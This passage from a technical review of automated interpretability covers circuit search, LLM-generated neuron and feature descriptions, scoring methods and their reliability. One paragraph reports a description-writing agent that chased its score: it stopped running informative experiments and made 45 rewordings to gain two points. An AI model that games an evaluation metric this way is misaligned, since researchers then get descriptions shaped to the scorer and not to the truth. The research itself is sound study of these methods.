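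A pipeline that tested many hypotheses in this way would have to guard against misleadingly high scores. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire activation vector does. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, one direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of switching the whole input. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the remaining directions must contribute about −2, so the search has picked a direction whose effect the rest of the state normally counteracts. Changing only the training objective, to match the network's own effect instead of maximizing the effect, removed most of the excess. Copying the entire state at the same place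 is an easy check, and an automated pipeline should probably always include it.

Allowing curved transformations as well as rotations makes the search even more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, a non-linear search reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids this, but some concepts may not have a linear representation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods. Because a non-linear search can score perfectly even on random networks, higher scores alone are weak evidence that those methods found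 better units.

Unsupervised methods need neither labels nor a hypothesis. Dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder, looks for a set of directions that can rebuild each activation vector from just a few of them. This produces a finite list, perhaps 16,384 directions for one layer, which software can search by patching or attribution patching as if the directions were neurons. But the list depends on which layer, text, dictionary size and strength of sparsity reward someone chose for training, and no later search can find a direction that training left out. The training objective also doesn't measure how the directions affect the model's output, so researchers still have to run the causal tests.

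### What complexity theory rules out

Scoring units one at a time is easy in complexity-theory terms, because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of units. Finding the best set of units is harder. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied that problem for networks made entirely of MLP layers, with neurons as the units.

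Finding a set of units, of at most a given size, that reproduces the network's output by itself is NP-hard, even for a single input. A method that always solved an NP-hard problem quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the set to work on every possible input puts the problem in a class that is probably harder still. Finding a small set whose ablation or patching changes the output is also NP-hard. These problems remain hard in shallow networks, and for many of them there is no efficient way even to find a set guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

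Some simpler questions are tractable. Software can quickly find all the neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on every counterexample. It can also check whether any combination of neurons from a suspect group affects the output if the group is small, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

The most useful tractable target may be what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Binary search can find one in GPT-2 small. With the neurons in any fixed order, keeping all of them works, and keeping none presumably fails. The search tests the first half, then repeatedly halves the gap between a number of neurons that fails and a number that works, until the two differ by one neuron. Removing that neuron from the working set breaks the behaviour.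 The search takes at most 16 tests, but the set may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

Better guarantees require more tests, according to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). One procedure removes neurons one at a time until no single neuron can be removed. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of neurons, up to about 1.4 billion for GPT-2 small. The remaining neurons can still include unnecessary ones. In one of the paper's examples, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR, under which two identical inputs cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy of x₁ alone gives the wrong output, so the procedure keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged.

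Hadad and colleagues also make each test stricter, using software that proves a circuit correct over a continuous range of inputs. In the small vision models they studied, tiny changes to the inputs could break circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs. The computation these proofs require is a serious obstacle to using them on large language models.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network (assuming, as is widely believed, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution), but training might produce networks that are much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, citing the mixed record of current methods. I would put less weight on that record, since a search over neurons could also give poor results because neurons are the wrong units. Some of the hard problems can also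 be translated exactly into logic puzzles, and good solvers for these often do well in practice on problems that are hard in theory.

These results mean that an automated pipeline shouldn't label the circuit it finds as the smallest or the only one. They also apply to transformers when the units are neurons, because transformers contain MLP blocks. Researchers can still rank units, train a probe or find a circuit that is good enough for a given purpose.

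The table gives the number of candidates in GPT-2 small and roughly how much computation it takes to search them. All the patching methods also need a task, pairs of prompts and an output measure.

| Unit | Number | Search method | Cost | What the researcher must also supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | Patch each one | 12 patched passes per prompt | Nothing more |
| Attention head | 144 | Patch each one, or attribution patching | 144 patched passes per prompt, or 2 forward and 1 backward | Nothing more |
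| MLP neuron | 36,864 | Patch each one, or attribution patching | 36,864 patched passes per prompt, or 2 forward and 1 backward | Nothing more |
| Pair of neurons | 6.8 × 10^8 | Patch each pair | 6.8 × 10^8 patched passes per prompt | Nothing more |
| Set of neurons of any size | 2^36,864 | Greedy search or a learned mask | Tens of thousands of tests per greedy sweep, or one training run; NP-hard to guarantee the smallest set | A standard for how closely the set must match the model |
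| Direction for a known concept | Infinite | Probe | One small classifier per concept and layer | Labelled examples |
| Subspace for a variable in an algorithm | Infinite | Distributed alignment search | One training run per variable, layer and token position | A hypothesised algorithm |
| Direction from a learned dictionary | Infinite before training, then a list of fixed length | Sparse autoencoder, followed by patching or attribution patching | One large training run per layer, then the same as for neurons | A body of text, a dictionary size and a sparsity setting |

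## How a unit is described and scored automatically

A search produces a list of units but doesn't explain what each one does. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used language models to write those explanations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions. Later pipelines follow the same outline but change the unit and the test. The score matters because nobody can check hundreds of thousands of descriptions by hand.

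### Explain, simulate and score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of training data through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave the explainer, GPT-4, the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing every token next to its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator and used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

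Suppose the description is "names of fruit" and the new excerpt is "the peach and the plum".

| Token | the | peach | and | the | plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated activation (s) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The real activations average 3.6 and the simulated ones average 3, so

r = Σ(a − 3.6)(s − 3) / √(Σ(a − 3.6)² × Σ(s − 3)²) = 71 / √(81.2 × 80) ≈ 0.88.

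A perfect simulation would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron would score about 0. The simulator ranked the two fruits in the wrong order but still scored well, because it gave high values to the right words. Weak activations have little effect on the correlation. If the simulator had predicted exactly 8 and 9 for the fruits and 0 for everything else, it would have scored 0.996, even though "names of fruit" doesn't explain why the neuron responds to "and".

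Bills and colleagues also had a causal test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in their course notes. The researcher replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change, then does the same with the neuron fixed at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

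If the two changes are 0.02 and 0.08, the score is 0.75. This score takes much more computation, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives reason to doubt that a good correlation is enough. It tested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that referred to the described concept, and whether the neuron played a causal part in how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. OpenAI had raised a similar concern in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to capitalise the next word,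 or it might count sentences, and the same description would score equally well in both cases.

Most of the 2023 descriptions scored poorly even on correlation, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. Better prompts helped only a little. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list of activations with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active words, which cut the length of the prompt by more than half. The average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4.

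### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must produce a number for every token. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed tests that need less compute and built them into an open-source library, now called Delphi, for describing the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature is inactive on nearly all text, so what a description can predict is mostly whether the feature is active. Delphi therefore treats the description as a yes-or-no classifier.

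In the detection test, the scorer reads the description and a few short excerpts, and must pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, each excerpt has some words marked, and the scorer must judge whether those are the words that activate the feature. One of Delphi's sample prompts has the description "words related to American football positions". For detection, the scorer should accept a sentence about a tight end and reject one about *The Lord of the Rings*. For fuzzing, it should accept a sentence with "tight end" marked and reject one about coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

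In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) typically used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, with the activating ones spread evenly from the weakest tenth of activations to the strongest. A scorer that accepts 80 of the activating excerpts and 10 of the others gets 170 out of 200 right, or 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9b, the median feature scored about 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, while random descriptions scored 51% on both.

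With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection cost $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676. Simulation cost $3,600 if the software could read the scorer's probabilities for the whole excerpt at once, and $18,700 if it had to request them one token at a time. Detection and fuzzing also agreed with human raters about as well as simulation did. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

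The two Delphi tests can disagree. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. Most of its activations were on "is". The scorer could match a marked "is" to the description, but almost any sentence contains a linking verb, so the description didn't help it pick out the sentences that activate the feature.

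Both tests are weak at catching descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a random sample of non-activating text will rarely contain "stop", so the error has little effect on the score. Replacing the random sample with excerpts that activate similar features would make the test harder. EleutherAI tried this but left it unfinished.

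The examples given to the explainer also affect the description. Paulo and colleagues show this with a feature for the word "buffer". Given only the strongest activations, the explainer described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. Given a sample of all activations, it also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 74% to 93%. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer used the wider sample to write a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, compared with 89% for the description based on the strongest activations. On average, descriptions based on the wider sample scored higher. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer made little difference, and both wrote descriptions that scored about as well as a human's.

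### When fuller descriptions score worse

Similar scores from different explainers could mean that the descriptions are about as good as they can be, or that the tests can't detect an improvement. Parkhamchuk and Payne investigated this in a project for SPAR, a research training programme, and published it on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. They began by checking Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

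Of the 50 descriptions, 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was better understood by its effect on the output. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to list markers of dates and times when 14 would have been enough. Two were wrong, including one that described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u". The 38% failure rate is rough, since a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to a half. It also depends on the paper's own criteria, and some of the failed descriptions would have passed under a standard that ignored effects on the output.

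They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write sentences to test its hypothesis, amplify the feature while the model generated text, and score its own drafts. Human interpretability experts also wrote descriptions, using the online tool Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring. For the 27 features scored with all three methods, the average scores were as follows.

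| Source of description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Full average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding test converts the description and the excerpts into vectors and checks whether the activating excerpts lie closer to the description than the others do. On the full average, the humans scored 16 points below Delphi. The post's summary makes the gap look larger because it compares the humans' score on detection alone (58%) with the full averages for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). The 16-point gap comes almost entirely from detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the description, and nearly disappears on the embedding test.

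One feature responds to "so far", and the human expert noticed that it also responds to "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's description, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human's scored 59%. A description can score this well without mentioning the rarer phrases. For example, if 95 of 100 activating excerpts contain "so far" and the other five contain the rarer phrases, a scorer with the short description can accept the 95 and reject all 100 non-activating excerpts, for a total of 97.5%. Mentioning the rarer phrases can add at most 2.5 points, and it loses far more if the longer wording confuses the scorer.

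If half the excerpts activated the feature and the scorer correctly rejected all the others, a score of 59% means it identified only 18% of the activating ones. Another human description, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5%, well below guessing. Reversing every answer would have scored 69.5%, so the description contained useful information that the scorer misapplied.

Descriptions of a feature's effect on the output have a different problem, because the scorer has to infer what Gemma was about to predict at each point in an excerpt. This is much harder than looking for a topic. For example, a human expert described one feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's input scored 85.5%.

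Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that scores have a ceiling because some features are too jumbled for any short description. They call their evidence weak, but some of their results fit this explanation. The best description averaged 91.6% for five features whose activations fell mostly on a single token, and 76.7% for the five with the most scattered activations. The agent's scores also correlated with Delphi's across features, at 0.81.

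The humans' low scores are weak evidence of a ceiling, though. If the human descriptions really were better, the tests didn't detect it, and a plateau in the scores could be a limit of the scorer. It's also unclear whether they were better, since the experts wrote them to meet the project's own criteria and the post reports no blind comparison. And the scores hadn't reached a ceiling, because a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues collected judgements that didn't depend on a scorer, and most badly described features seemed to have no pattern to find. This is better evidence that the features are the problem.

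Optimising this kind of score can change how a pipeline tests and describes features, as it did with the agent. As its developers revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because that style scored higher. It rarely amplified features to see their effects, since the results didn't raise its score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then made 45 attempts at rewording its answer to gain two points.

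The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that price, describing 307,200 units, the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL, would cost between about $120,000 and $522,000. Running both Delphi tests on that many units would cost about $3,900 at the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues give, and writing the descriptions would add little. Such an agent is affordable for a few hundred units that a search has already picked out, but its descriptions would have to be much better to justify using it on a whole model.

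### What activation-based scores miss

Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A test that uses only the strongest examples will therefore overrate the description. Delphi avoids this by sampling from each decile of the activation distribution, and its scores are lower for weaker activations, especially when the description was written from the strongest examples. It's still unclear how much a description should say about weak activations. They may be noise from the autoencoder, or they may affect the model in ways nobody has checked.

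Even an accurate record of where a unit is active doesn't show what activated it. The cause may be a much earlier word that attention drew on, rather than the marked word. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) attributes vague descriptions such as "variety of words on variety of topics" to this problem. Its method, for features of a transcoder (a sparse substitute for an MLP block), traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation and hides the rest from the explainer. For features that depend on a single token, the method can skip the explainer by reading candidate words off the weights and keeping those that activate the feature when run through the model.

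A description can also start from how the unit affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business and competition. Someone who saw only those inputs would label it "competition in business", but amplifying the feature makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars.

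They use two methods to find such effects. One multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W that turns the residual stream into logits:

token scores = W × LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature promotes most directly, and finding them takes one matrix multiplication and no text. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 short prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. In both cases an explainer then turns the list of tokens into a description.

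To score these descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same for two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For features of Gemma-2's residual stream, the language model chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating inputs and 57% with those based on the matrix. Input-based descriptions did better on a second test, which measured how well they predicted what activates a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Of 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, only 41 agreed closely.

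Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features that never seem to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features and wrote prompts using the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successes came from prompts containing only a start-of-text marker and one token, so they show that the features can activate but not that they do anything in ordinary text. The output methods also can't describe a feature whose effect can't naturally be put into words, such as one that tracks position.

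A feature can score low on the usual tests and still be interpretable. Paulo and colleagues amplified features while a model wrote text, then measured how much more plausible a scorer found each feature's description after reading that text. This measure had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One of their features has no simple pattern in its inputs and scored 60% on detection, but it makes the model produce words about reputation. In the SPAR project, about 15% of the features were of this kind, and the automated methods described all of them wrongly.

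A feature may also fail to activate on text that fits its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to the examples that activate it. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini received 15 activating excerpts and wrote ten new ones of the same kind. If seven of the ten activated the feature, its sensitivity was 0.7. The method doesn't use a description, so a bad description can't lower the score.

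They applied it to an autoencoder with a million features, sampling 10,000 and keeping 2,061 after removing rare features and those that stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened. Most of these had good sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with high description scores, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne overstate this result when they cite it as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The true rate could be higher than 6%, however, because the filter favoured simple, common features.

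The new texts seem to have been fair tests. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Missing texts that fit the description is a serious failure for a monitor. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only half of all harmful requests, its description can still score well because every excerpt that activates it is a harmful request. One known cause of such misses is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates instead of the general one in some cases.

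### How much the score depends on the sample

Scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

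reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

If scores differ between features with a variance of 0.01, and repeated scores of one feature have a variance of 0.04, the reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. By convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. When only the random draw changed, detection had a reliability of 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, and simulation had a reliability of about zero. The top ten features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human raters, was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

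Average scores over many features were much steadier. On four different bodies of text, the average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The 16-point gap between Delphi and the human experts is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky sample, but the two-point gap between Delphi and the agent easily could. Differences between types of autoencoder were small compared with the effects of these arbitrary choices. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer of each model, so other set-ups may be more stable. Even so, a pipeline that selects individual units by score should at least repeat the scoring on a new sample.

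### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is whether units from an untrained network score badly, as they should if a high score is a sign that a unit is part of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

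Heap and colleagues described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The separation was better in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred. Features from this control scored close to chance, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

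The likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of its input. Each occurrence of "dog" starts from the same vector, and random layers transform that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then learn a direction for "dog", and the explainer will describe it correctly. In trained models, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract things, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score does not measure this difference.

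Paulo and colleagues' baseline, a median fuzzing score of only 55%, is compatible with Heap and colleagues' result because the two studies randomised different components. Paulo and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and kept the trained language model, while Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoder and randomised the language model. The baseline shows that training an autoencoder finds directions that are easier to describe than random ones, and Heap and colleagues' result shows that it can do this even when the language model has learned nothing.

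This limits the use of scores for choosing a unit. Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder features score well above neurons, which shows that the features are easier to describe but not that the network uses them. Bills and colleagues had already shown that a direction can be optimized to score well, whether or not later layers use it. They started from random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, then alternated between describing each direction and adjusting it to fit its description. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons.

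Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model. If features average 80% on the trained model and 78% on the random one, the 80% is almost no evidence of what training produced. The trained model may well still use an individual feature, such as a simple detector for "dog", but only an intervention can show whether it does. Description scores can also mislead researchers choosing the size of a dictionary. Larger dictionaries tend to score higher, but Tian and colleagues found that they have lower average sensitivity in all seven types of autoencoder they compared. A team that relied on the description score alone would choose the largest dictionary, and its features would more often miss the text they appear to detect.

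## Individual neurons as the unit

Neurons are the natural unit to try first. A pipeline can measure them without first training a second network, and two laboratories that look at neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B will be studying the same thing. Neuron activations are also exact, whereas a learned dictionary only approximates them and leaves some of the model's behaviour in an error term that nobody can interpret.

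Many researchers gave up on neurons as the unit of analysis, largely because of results from 2023. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a correlation above 0.7, where a description accounts for about half the variance in the activations. That scoring combined random excerpts with the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. On random excerpts alone, 732 neurons (0.2%) passed. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a small one-layer model by hand on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

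A low score could also have come from a weak explainer or a weak simulator. But superposition gave researchers a reason to expect neurons to score badly, and sparse autoencoders seemed to address the problem, so much of the field switched to learned features. Several results from 2026 suggest that this switch may have been premature.

### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be hard to describe and still be a useful part of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the research laboratory Transluce tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The parents" takes "are", while "The parent" takes "is". They measured the model's output as the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

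They gave every neuron an attribution score from 300 pairs of sentences and kept the neurons with the highest scores. Then they fixed all the other neurons at their average values and measured, on 40 new pairs, how much of the gap remained:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit intact − gap with everything ablated) / (normal gap − gap with everything ablated).

If these gaps are 3.7, 1 and 4, the faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. A companion measure, completeness, is computed with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A good circuit scores near 1 on faithfulness and near 0 on completeness.

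Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by treating the entries of the MLP block's output vector as neurons. The actual neurons are the activations one step earlier, before the matrix W₂ is applied. When a neuron fires, W₂ turns its activation into a vector that changes nearly all 4,096 entries of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit built from output entries has to keep most of them to preserve the neuron's contribution. A circuit built from activations needs only one number. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

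The attribution method also mattered. Llama's neurons use the SiLU function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of −1.28, the multiplier is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. The curve is flat at that point, so a gradient-based estimate of the input's contribution is zero, even though the input moved the output from 0 to −0.28. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between a baseline input and the actual one. This took ten backward passes in Arora and colleagues' set-up, and the estimates are still noisy in deep models.

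Their preferred method, RelP, freezes the multiplier at its actual value, so the estimate is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is correct. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling steps, and it takes one backward pass. They use the frozen network only to rank the neurons, then test the unmodified model.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features did. RelP eliminated this difference, since it helped the autoencoder features only slightly. With RelP, about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues report the same pattern when the attribution step doesn't use matched pairs of sentences, which is useful for automation because nobody has to write a counterfactual for each example.

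The 200 neurons in the circuit are only those whose values have to change from one sentence to the next, because all the other neurons stay at their average values. A neuron that must be on for every sentence could be essential and never appear in the circuit, so the figure doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough to do grammar. The main comparison also covers only one family of short, templated sentences and one set of autoencoders, though additional results from two Gemma models, with their own autoencoders, support the same conclusion.

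In a less artificial test, Arora and colleagues repeated a case study that others had done with transcoders, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering them. Neurons seem at least competitive with learned features for finding the parts of a model that matter to its answer, and they need no extra training.

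### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

A pipeline still has to describe the neurons it finds. *NeuronScope* gives several descriptions to each neuron that responds to several things. One agent reads the text that activates the neuron most strongly and lists every plausible trigger. Another breaks the list into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A final agent repeatedly rewrites one description per group, guided by the scores of its earlier attempts. The gains level off after about five rounds.

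Rewriting the descriptions helped in all twelve combinations of model and layer, raising the average correlation with the neuron's activations by about 0.05 to 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages rose from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52. The main comparison is with the same system without rewriting, so it shows the benefit of revising descriptions, not of splitting neurons. The method also takes a lot of computation. With five meanings per neuron and five rounds per meaning, describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 11 million rounds of rewriting and scoring.

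NeuronScope finds an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and two and a half in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers depend heavily on the procedure, because NeuronScope instructs its first agent to keep every plausible cue. *DUNE* (2026) divides neurons into subunits and found 24, 19 and 24 subunits in three neurons of a very small Gemma model. One of those neurons responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet a single description of it had scored 0.93. A description can therefore score high even when the neuron has several meanings, as the label "A or B" did in the two-coordinate example.

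### Looking for one meaning instead

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons don't need splitting, because the inputs that trigger each one share a meaning that researchers overlooked. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and promises a companion paper with the technical details.

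His best-known example is neuron 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now reads it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a Dobermann's face does not excite it. None of this follows from the label "cats and cars", so the new reading seems to be an improvement.

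The label "V shape" may be incomplete. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. A pipeline that relied on the label would need to test whether a plain V excites the neuron as strongly as a cat's face does, and to account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues found among its triggers.

Cammarata also rejects the evidence that first suggested superposition, a car signal that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there, some later neuron would have to read it back out, and he reports that none does. He then improved InceptionV1's architecture and retrained it with the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. When he trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes,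 the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, whereas superposition would predict that a network short of neurons puts unrelated things together. This is good evidence about an image classifier, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

For language models, he proposes a different explanation of neurons that look polysemantic, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from its first meaning into related ones, and then from those into others. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think them unrelated.

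AI tools make it much easier to find links between the seemingly unrelated inputs that activate a neuron. In an example quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron in a frontier model responded mainly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. Few human raters would have thought to decode them or had the time, but a language model can do this kind of check for every neuron. Cammarata wants AI agents to run such experiments on a large scale, studying the network's own neurons instead of a dictionary learned from them.

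### Three audits that measure different things

In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which can be positive or negative. The neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each end, or pole, can have its own meaning. In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times reports that an audit of GPT-2 XL found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

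| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole of a neuron |
| Criterion | Description predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures, which news reports often set side by side, aren't comparable, as thezvi points out. The two GPT-2 XL figures are more informative because they concern the same network. Its neurons didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion or both. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise.

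The two criteria can disagree in either direction. A neuron might have one meaning because it responds only to sarcasm, yet have a correlation of 0.4 because no short description predicts how strongly it responds. The Gemma neuron for mathematical notation and everyday prose might well fail a test for one main meaning, although its description scored 0.93. Converting one figure into the other would require scoring the same neurons both ways.

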